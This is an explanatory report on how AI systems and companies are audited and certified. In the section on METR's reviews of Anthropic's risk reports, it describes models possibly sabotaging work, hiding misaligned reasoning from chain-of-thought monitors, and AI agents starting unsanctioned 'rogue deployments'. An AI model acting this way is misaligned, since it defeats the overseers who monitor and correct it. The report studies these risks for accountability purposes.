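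Missing data can matter as much as chance. Suppose another 20 applicants left their sex blank, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If those 10 were all men and the rejected 10 were all women, the impact ratio would fall to 0.67, while the reverse would make it exactly 1. Gerchick and colleagues list missing demographic data among the main weaknesses of the bias audits published under the New York law. They also criticise some auditors for using test data instead of real hiring records.

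The choice of measure can also hide a problem. When a tool scores applicants but leaves the selection to the employer, auditors working under the New York rules compare how often each group scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, this comparison may be a poor guide to who gets an interview, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top tenth at very different rates.

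An impact ratio does not show why a gap exists. The women in the sample may have had less of some experience the job requires, or the tool may have learned from biased managers' past decisions. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor needs the training data and design records as well as the outputs.

### From draft report to repairs

Auditors normally show the company their findings before they finish the audit. Its engineers may point out that the auditors tested an outdated version or misread a log, but the company may also use this chance to bargain over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose allowing comments only at set points and including the company's objections and the auditors' replies in the audit record.

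In the final report, the auditors should state what they left out and why, including any access requests the company refused. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count a refusal against the company if it had no good reason, as standards for financial auditors already provide.

After the developer fixes a fault, the auditor tests again, preferably with new cases, because a developer can get a model to pass the old ones by training on them. Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the cause of the fault untouched. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' test questions or train on them. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in a test set to help them detect later whether a model was trained on it.

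### The four AI Assurance Levels

A bias audit of a hiring tool deals with one product and a few measurable outcomes. An audit of a frontier developer has to cover many models, some of them secret, and claims about things that have not happened yet. It also leaves the auditor taking more on trust. Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels around how much of that trust remains:

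| Level | Time and access | What the auditors still assume | Cost (a loose estimate) | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
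| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

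Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. At AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks testing the model on hacking tasks, first with its safety filters on and then with them off. If the model fails the tasks, the auditors can report that they found no evidence of the ability. But they could easily have missed an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and they would not know about any stronger model the company had not mentioned.

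At AAL-2, the auditors would also rerun some of the company's own tests to see whether it had reported only the favourable results. They would read the records of the decision to release the model and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks would expose carelessness, but probably not a well-planned deception.

AAL-3 auditors would look for undisclosed models by checking how the company used its computing power. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so if the disclosed training runs account for the hours the company's chips were used, little is left for training a large model in secret. A company could still defeat this check by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to rule out such tampering as well, with a degree of confidence that Brundage and colleagues compare to the verification of arms control treaties.

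They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The forecasts for the two higher levels depend on investment in methods that barely exist.

### An early case: METR and Anthropic

In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might carry out sabotage of their own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent about ten weeks checking their argument (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

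Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, a parallel review by one of its own teams and samples of its test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. Another, which METR asked Anthropic to confirm, was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's monitors rely partly on reading this text, and a model penalised for stating a bad intention might learn to hide the intention rather than drop it.

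Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who had accepted it would have passed on a mistake.

METR also wanted to compare the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models.

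The review relied on the company's own statements, which places it at about AAL-1. It falls short of that level in one respect, because METR drew on its earlier tests of Claude models instead of running new ones. But METR saw more internal material than an outside tester normally would.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, which made some of Anthropic's evidence less reassuring. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to check the review before publication, but METR reports that Anthropic made no changes.

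### Fuller assessments in 2026

METR kept reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and began to publish more about the process. METR (2026) issued separate reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) issued two reviews of Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating research and development. Each pair of reviews came with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the assessment changed as Anthropic revised its text.

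In all of these cases, the company made the argument and METR criticised it, whereas METR designed the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies had no right to approve. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

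This assessment went beyond AAL-1 because it covered companies and not just single models. But any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and the companies could redact non-public information about themselves. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Redactions can change what the public learns. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's assessment of a later Anthropic report. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate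 was to 2.

Evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with the company as evaluators. Access like METR's could meet several of the conditions for AAL-2, provided the evaluators use it to check the company's claims directly and not just to read more of its documents.

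### When a finding stops applying

An audit finding covers the version and settings that the auditors examined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR says it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. A developer can also change a system without changing its model, by loosening a filter, rewriting the standing instructions or connecting the model to a new tool. Any of these changes can affect how easily people can misuse the system.

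Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can shift from day to day. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. A new version of the underlying model, or a first use on a different kind of job, would clearly justify testing the CV-screening tool again.

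## How is an AI product or company certified?

A certifier gathers evidence much as an auditor does, then decides whether to issue a certificate and, if it does, keeps checking that the holder still qualifies. It can certify a product or the way a company works. Most certificates that large AI developers advertise are of the second kind and are based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI.

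### From scope statement to renewal

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It starts by writing a scope statement, which lists the products, offices and activities its management system covers. If the vendor includes the screening tool but leaves out a chatbot it sells to the same employers, the certificate will not cover the chatbot.

The vendor then assesses its risks and chooses measures, called controls, to deal with them. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a seller of voice agents. The groups include data, impact assessment and relations with suppliers. The vendor records its choices in a "statement of applicability" and gives a reason for each control it adopts or leaves out. It has a lot of freedom in choosing, because the standard "does not mandate specific AI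 controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page.

The certifier audits the vendor in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. They then interview staff, on site or partly by remote meeting, and compare a sample of records with the written procedures. If the vendor's policy requires a bias test before every release, for example, and the auditors find no test on file for two of the six releases they sample, they record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. If it looks like an isolated lapse, they class it as minor, and the vendor can send in a plan for correcting it. If the vendor has never run the tests, the nonconformity is major, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. The vendor must also look for the cause. If the release checklist never mentioned the test, staff would soon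 skip it again unless it was added.

Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples parts of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewal. Between these visits, the certifier can carry out a special audit, and can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and reported a year later that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings.

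### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The new standard covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, appeals and complaints. One annex sets rules for how long an audit should take, which limits how far certifiers can undercut each other by offering shorter audits.

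BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that specific competence rules are needed because the market is new. An auditor with ten years' experience in information security can check that a bias test took place, but may not be able to tell whether the test was any good.

An accreditor then checks the certifier, typically by reviewing its files and watching some of its audits. Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers, as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, the American firm that certified both AWS and Anthropic. Both companies announced their first certificates before ISO published that standard.

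### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A certificate is usually short. In one for Automation Anywhere, which makes office automation software, A-LIGN (2025) confirms that the company "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001" and gives the date of the decision. The scope covers the company's AI-based products, including those that use other companies' language models through services such as Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. The certificate therefore covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of these models, not the models themselves.

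AWS's scope originally named four services: Bedrock (which gives customers access to AI models), the workplace assistant Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. AWS tells customers that the certificate covers its "AI management process" for the named services, and that customers are not certified by association. An employer that builds its own CV-screening tool on Bedrock therefore cannot claim AWS's certificate for it.

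When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its framework. A management-system auditor checks whether the company has a suitable testing procedure and follows it. The certificate does not cover the test results, so it does not show that Anthropic's models behave as intended or that their outputs are safe or fair.

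The same applies to the CV-screening vendor, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum impact ratio. A vendor that chose a target of 0.60, documented its reasons and followed its own procedures could in principle get a certificate, while a vendor whose tool had a ratio of 0.95 could be refused one for keeping poor records.

Some certifiers print such limits on the certificate itself. On Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, EY CertifyPoint warns that it is not vouching for how well the company performs, explaining that the assessment relied on samples. The certificate also does not authorise Google to label its products or services as certified.

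### Who holds one in late 2026

Several of the largest AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with different scopes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an entry created or renewed in October 2025. Google's certification covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers use AI models on its cloud. Microsoft also reports regular audits of Microsoft 365 Copilot. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its open Granite models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Oracle announced certification of its AI services in March 2026 (Menhinick and Faini, *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers*, 2026).

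It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but none for that standard. The list may be incomplete, though, because it lacks a cloud-security certificate that StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' credentials, records for OpenAI.

### Why a learned system is harder to certify

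A product certificate has to make a claim about the system itself. Engineers know a kettle's main hazards, and one kettle behaves much like the next. A machine-learning system, however, learns its rules from data, so nobody can work out from the code how it will treat every new case. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, compare it to a knife that was trained on various fruits and vegetables and then cannot cut one variety of apple. A certifier can only test the system on a sample of cases and infer how it will do on the rest.

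TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing a scheme of this kind with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which has about 200 requirements. The procedure resembles the ISO cycle, with document review, interviews, yearly monitoring and a three-year certificate, but adds a technical inspection. The scheme has four levels of criticality, from applications that can do no harm to those that could kill many people. In 2021, TÜV AUSTRIA would certify only the two lowest levels, and only for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

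*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version whose core is a test of whether the system does its job in a defined setting. This version also covers software security, ethics and data privacy.

**Defining the domain.** The developer has to describe where the system will work precisely enough for an outsider to draw test cases at random. Schweighofer and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. The description would include the machine, the camera's resolution, the sizes and colours of the parts, and how to pick the sample. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and the rest red. In a simple random sample, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly would score 80%. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it would score 50%, and a system would have to be right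 on at least 60% of the red parts to score 80%. Both samples are legitimate, but a buyer needs to know which one the tester used to interpret the score.

Developers often get this step wrong. In its audits, TÜV AUSTRIA has found systems meant for all of Europe that developers had trained and tested only on data from the German-speaking countries. For the CV-screening tool, "applications for shop jobs in Britain" might be a workable domain, but "recruitment" is far too vague.

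**Setting thresholds.** The developer must also decide how well the system has to perform, based on what would happen if it failed. A missed scratch matters more on an aircraft part than on a garden chair. Fairness is especially difficult because common definitions can conflict. One requires a tool to select the same share of each group, and another requires it to select the same share of each group's qualified members. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a driving job have the necessary licence, a tool that selects all the licence holders and nobody else satisfies the second definition but not the first. Schweighofer and colleagues, like the Certification Working Group, leave the choice of definition to society and lawmakers.

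**Testing the sample.** Suppose the scratch detector must be right more than 90% of the time, and it gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well by luck about 12% of the time. That is above the usual limit of 5%, so the detector does not pass. If it gets 188 of 200 right, its score is still 94%, but a 90% accurate system would do at least that well only about 3% of the time, so the detector passes.

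As with repeat audits, the test cases must be new to the developer, so Nessler and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed set of certification questions.

**Handling updates.** Like an audit finding, a test result applies only to the version examined, so Winter and colleagues do not allow changes to a certified model without a follow-up audit. Repeating the test for each new version creates another problem, because every test has up to a 5% chance of passing a system that falls short. A developer that submitted ten inadequate versions could have a 40% chance of getting at least one through:

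1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

(This assumes that each version is just short of the threshold and that the tests are independent.)

Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the 5% risk of a false pass among the versions in advance. With five planned versions, each would get 1%. If the first version passes, its share carries over and the second is tested at 2%. If it fails, its share is lost and the second is tested at 1%. This keeps the overall risk at 5% but makes each test harder. At the 1% level, 188 correct answers out of 200 would no longer be enough, so a developer that updates its product often would need much larger samples.

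**Watching for change.** A certified model can also get worse without an update if the cases it receives change. The developer may not know the right answers for new cases, and so cannot measure accuracy directly, but it can compare the new cases with the old ones. Schweighofer and colleagues give a formula for the worst possible effect:

|old error rate − new error rate| ≤ d(p, q).

Here p and q are the old and new mixes of cases, and d is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If the share of red parts rose from 20% to 35% and nothing else changed, the distance would be 0.15, so the error rate could rise by at most 15 percentage points. The formula assumes that the right answer for any given part stays the same, so it would not apply if the factory changed its definition of a scratch.

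Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is not accredited and is not the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some products. In September 2025, they wrote that existing accredited schemes focused on management or on individual aspects of performance, largely because the technical questions were still being researched.

### From principles to tests

A Swiss project shows how much work it takes to turn general principles into checks that a certifier can carry out. Forster, Schilling and colleagues worked with the certification company CertX and began with 38 laws, standards and guidance documents (*AI Assessment in Practice*). These described what a trustworthy system should be like but did not give clear instructions for measuring it, so the researchers also reviewed 95 technical methods and chose about 50 for trials.

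The version that Forster and colleagues describe has 139 objectives and 260 ways of showing that a system meets them. One objective is to define how to measure the system's performance, and anyone seeking certification has to justify their choice of measures. Other objectives call for a documented process or a technical test. There are 62 objectives for human oversight and only 2 for safety. Objectives for fairness and data privacy had not yet been added, so a job applicant could not have learned anything about discrimination from a certificate based on that version. Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

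### IEEE CertifAIEd and AIUC-1

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs a certification scheme for AI products called CertifAIEd, with criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to IEEE, the assessors and the developer agree on the scope, identify the product's ethical risks and the criteria that apply, and then evaluate the evidence. If the product meets the criteria, the developer can display a mark. Although this is called "product certification", IEEE says it assesses the ethics governance of a system's design and implementation, so it falls somewhere between certifying a product and certifying a process.

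AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while audit firms such as Schellman collect other evidence. AIUC also offers insurance for agents. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

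Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The idea is that an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so it has a reason to test the agent properly. But AIUC also has a reason to pass applicants, because they may buy its insurance.

| Scheme | Object | Criteria | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system, within a stated scope | An international standard; the company chooses and justifies its controls | A certification body, which may be accredited |
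| TÜV AUSTRIA Trusted AI | A machine-learning system for a defined use | TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue, including minimum performance | TÜV AUSTRIA |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product and the ethics governance behind it | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | IEEE |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Security, safety and reliability | AIUC, using evidence from audit firms |

IEEE also certifies people under the CertifAIEd name. Candidates need at least a year's experience of using AI, and must take a course and pass an exam. Holders have shown that they know IEEE's framework, but not that they have applied it to any particular system. A vendor's certified staff may never have examined the tool it sells. The two certificates have almost the same name, so buyers can avoid confusing them by checking that the product itself appears in IEEE's public registry.

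### Is it worth certifying a process?

There is a good case for certifying how a company works, although this does not establish that its products are safe. A developer may release a new model every few months, and each release can make a product certificate out of date, but the company's procedures for testing and approving models change more slowly. A management audit can also cover things that no test of the model would reveal, such as who has the authority to stop a release and what happens to users' complaints. The auditors' yearly visits give staff a reason to keep following the procedures after the company is first certified.

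Nessler and colleagues take the opposite view of rules that produce a lot of documents without any testable level of quality. They call it "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent" to create trust in AI systems that nobody has properly assessed. Their target was a draft of the EU's AI Act and the standards that went with it, but the objection also applies to ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company can follow its procedures and still produce a bad model. (One of the three works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells the kind of testing they recommend.)

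Nessler and colleagues developed their method mainly for "locked" systems, which do not change after testing. They think a certifier could test a chatbot's answers to typical opening questions, but could not use random sampling to predict what a determined user will eventually get it to produce. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion to think that performance tests are enough, and auditors in their TÜV AUSTRIA scheme also examine how the developer collected its data and built the model.

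The objection is therefore strongest for products with a narrow purpose. An employer buying the CV-screening tool can reasonably ask for test results on applications like its own, and should not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. For a general-purpose model, no certifier can yet define the whole range of uses or test it adequately, so a process certificate may be the most a buyer can get. The certificate is still useful evidence about the company, as long as the buyer does not treat it as a safety test of the model.

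## What can audits and certificates do for ethics where no law requires them?

Many companies have published ethical principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency. No law requires them to keep to most of these principles, which are often too vague to tell whether a company has broken them. Auditors can help by turning a principle into questions with checkable answers. Certifiers have a harder job, because a certificate needs a pass mark and people disagree about what counts as ethical enough.

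### Checking a company against its principles

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a company, a department or a single AI system. The principles can be the company's own or come from an outside source, such as government guidelines.

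According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an AI system can pass ordinary engineering tests without meeting the company's ethical commitments, just as a power plant can run reliably while polluting its surroundings. Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool promises to treat applicants fairly. An ethics auditor would ask who decided what "fairly" means, whether anyone compared the results for different groups before release, and what the managers did if the comparison looked bad.

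Mökander (2023), in an Oxford thesis also called *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, gives three reasons the method is promising. Regular, transparent procedures help an organisation to govern itself well. Staff who look for risks during design can prevent harm that a later check would only record. Auditors who work separately from the organisation can judge it more objectively. He adds that most earlier research treated ethics-based auditing as a theoretical proposal and provided little evidence of how it works in a real company.

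### AstraZeneca's audit

Some of that evidence comes from the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. (AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate, and the two researchers acknowledge that such an arrangement can create pressure to report good news.)

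In November 2020, AstraZeneca published principles saying that its use of data and AI should be private, secure, explainable, transparent, fair, accountable, human-centric and socially beneficial. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm assessed how far the company had put them into practice. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI in general and examined selected projects in depth. They read documents and questioned managers and developers, but did not test any AI system or inspect its code or data. Even this fairly light audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly what one full-time employee does in a year.

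AstraZeneca's staff first struggled to decide what the principles applied to. The internal audit team worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians thought a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. The company settled this by listing examples instead of writing a definition. The principles did not cover a routine statistical test during data analysis, but did cover an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The list was practical, but it did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose projects for close review. Departments could therefore have put forward their best work, though Mökander and Floridi do not report that any did.

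Different parts of the company also understood risk differently. Researchers who worked with patient data thought of harm to patients, while the sales side thought of money and contracts. When the auditors asked about the training data for a system from an outside supplier, an employee replied that the supplier had not granted access to it. If auditors can question only what a company builds itself, managers have a reason to outsource sensitive projects. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to add ethical criteria to their purchasing rules.

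The clearest changes came while the company was preparing for the audit. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew the auditors were coming, and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show. One employee worried that the preparation was distracting from the audit's purpose. Awareness also spread slowly, and some staff had not heard of the company's compliance document by the time of the audit.

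Mökander and Floridi's study is good evidence that an ethics audit can get a large company to organise itself. However, they did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer, so the study does not show whether patients were better off.

### An audit before launch

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own employees to carry out while a product is still in development, when the company can still change or cancel it. They illustrate its five stages with an imaginary firm whose client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles:

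1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which of the company's principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is building each part, interview them, and begin a list of possible failures and their consequences. The smile detector might not work for autistic people, or for customers from cultures where people smile less in photographs.
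3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the project's documents, including a summary of the model's intended uses and performance (a "model card") and a description of the training data (a "datasheet"). For the booth, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
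5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The client might retrain the model on more varied faces, and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer switches it on.

The firm's other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. The audit has the same stages, but a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues accept that this audit might lead the firm to stall or abandon the project.

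Internal auditors usually see far more than outsiders do, and this method leaves a file of decisions that others can inspect later. But the auditors share an interest with their employer, as Raji and colleagues admit, and the company's leaders still decide whether to launch and can get rid of the auditors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

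In practice, auditors follow the five stages loosely. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 internal and external AI ethics auditors in seven countries. The auditors' work broadly matched the framework, but the documents varied from one job to the next and almost all the reports were for internal readers. Many of the auditors had no specific measure of success, and some had not thought about how to measure it before the interview.

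### Can anyone certify that a system is fair?

One of those auditors first planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair. "After I did some reading, I abandoned this idea," he said.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 500 from group A and 200 from group B would do it well. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A screening tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants in each group and 20% of the unsuitable ones, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

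The tool shortlists 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable people from group A, so a shortlisted applicant from A has an 80% chance of being suitable. This percentage is called the predictive value. The tool shortlists 160 suitable and 160 unsuitable people from group B, so the predictive value for B is only 50%. An employer who noticed this might start to distrust every shortlisted applicant from B.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If *p* is a group's base rate and *v* is the predictive value, then

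*v* / (1 − *v*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (share of suitable applicants shortlisted) / (share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted).

When the two groups have equal error rates, the last fraction is the same for both, so their predictive values can be equal only if their base rates are also equal. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never shortlists an unsuitable person.

The vendor can adjust the tool to meet a different requirement, but it then fails the first one. In every row of this table, the tool treats group A as before and shortlists 80% of B's suitable applicants:

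| Requirement | Applicants shortlisted from B | Share of B's unsuitable applicants shortlisted | Predictive value for B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 320 | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Equal predictive value | 200 | 5% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | 400 | 30% | 40% | 0.80 |

Each row meets one reasonable standard of fairness and violates the other two. An employer who pays for the interviews would probably prefer the second row, and most applicants from group B would prefer the third. A certifier who simply calls the tool "fair" has favoured one of these standards without disclosing it.

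The base rates may also be wrong. If the employer counts applicants as suitable based on whom past managers rated highly, and those managers underrated group B, then more than 200 of group B's applicants could do the job well. The AI Now Institute objects that numerical measures of fairness disguise value judgements of this kind, and that collecting more data does not remove bias from the circumstances in which it was collected.

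One response is to certify only process and disclosure. The certifier would confirm that the vendor chose a definition of fairness, gave its reasons, ran the test and published the result, and would leave readers to judge that result. ISO/IEC 42001 already takes roughly this approach to process. Mökander and Floridi's conclusions also suggest this approach, since they think ethical metrics are mainly useful for prompting discussion and informing design choices, not for deciding whether a system is "ethical". They mention the familiar problem that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But a vendor with terrible results could still be certified, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001, and publishing those results does little to help job applicants, who can't choose which tool an employer uses.

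The opposing view is that certifiers can justify minimum standards for outcomes even without an agreed definition of fairness. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a system's performance across groups has to be, and note that safety engineers usually set a level below which they treat risk as tolerable. Raji and colleagues think people could develop similar thresholds for ethics, though they call this a challenging problem.

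A minimum standard is easier to justify when it rules out results that no reasonable definition of fairness would accept. Suppose a tool picked 30% of group B at random while assessing group A as before. It would shortlist 30% of B's suitable applicants, compared with 80% of A's. Its predictive value for B would be 20% and its impact ratio 0.60, so it would fail all three requirements in the table. A certifier could refuse to certify it without deciding which requirement matters most. For tools that meet only some requirements, the certificate should name the measure the certifier used, such as "equal error rates for men and women", because nobody can check a claim that a tool is simply "fair". It should also give the results for the other measures.

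### Who should write the criteria?

Someone still has to choose what to measure and what minimum to require. Companies know their systems best, and AstraZeneca consulted employees and outside experts before adopting its principles. A company is entitled to hold itself to a stricter standard than the law does, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how many mistakes other people should tolerate, especially when stricter criteria would cost it money.

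Standards bodies involve more interest groups and have experience writing requirements that auditors can test. But taking part requires time and expertise, which large companies can supply more easily than groups of job applicants can. Casper and colleagues warn that well-resourced companies can shape the criteria and metrics, partly by choosing which auditors get privileged access. They also point out that people disagree about which AI behaviour is harmful, so a committee can miss a harm because nobody on it has experienced it.

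The people a system affects have the strongest claim to say which harms should count, because they live with its errors. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include marginalised groups and independent experts, who may spot assumptions the developers don't know they have made. But the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed mostly talked to technical staff, risk managers and executives, and only a few had sought out members of the public.

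The AI Now Institute fears that companies will present consultation as democratic control while asking people with little money or time to find faults. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on auditing in the EU, argues that involving affected people, like setting evaluation standards, is valuable only if third-party audits back it up. Without such an audit, participants may never find out whether the company did what they asked.

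A sensible arrangement would have affected people identify the harms, technical experts work out how to measure them, and a publicly accountable body set the minimum standard. Voluntary schemes usually lack such a body, but they can at least state on their certificates who set the standard.

### Audit-washing

Voluntary audits are easy to abuse because the company can choose the auditor, the scope, the criteria and whether to publish the result. If AstraZeneca had advertised that its AI had passed an ethics audit, many people would have assumed that someone had tested the AI, but the audit was for internal decision-makers. Mökander warns that, without established practices, such claims may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security.

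Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) noted that access to proprietary models is voluntary, so companies can also keep out auditors they don't want. Even repeated audits can miss the main problem. Several audits of the German payments company Wirecard failed to reveal that its business was a fraud, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* uses this example to argue for additional oversight by outsiders who need not follow established audit procedures.

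A clear scope, an independent auditor and a public report would answer much of this criticism.

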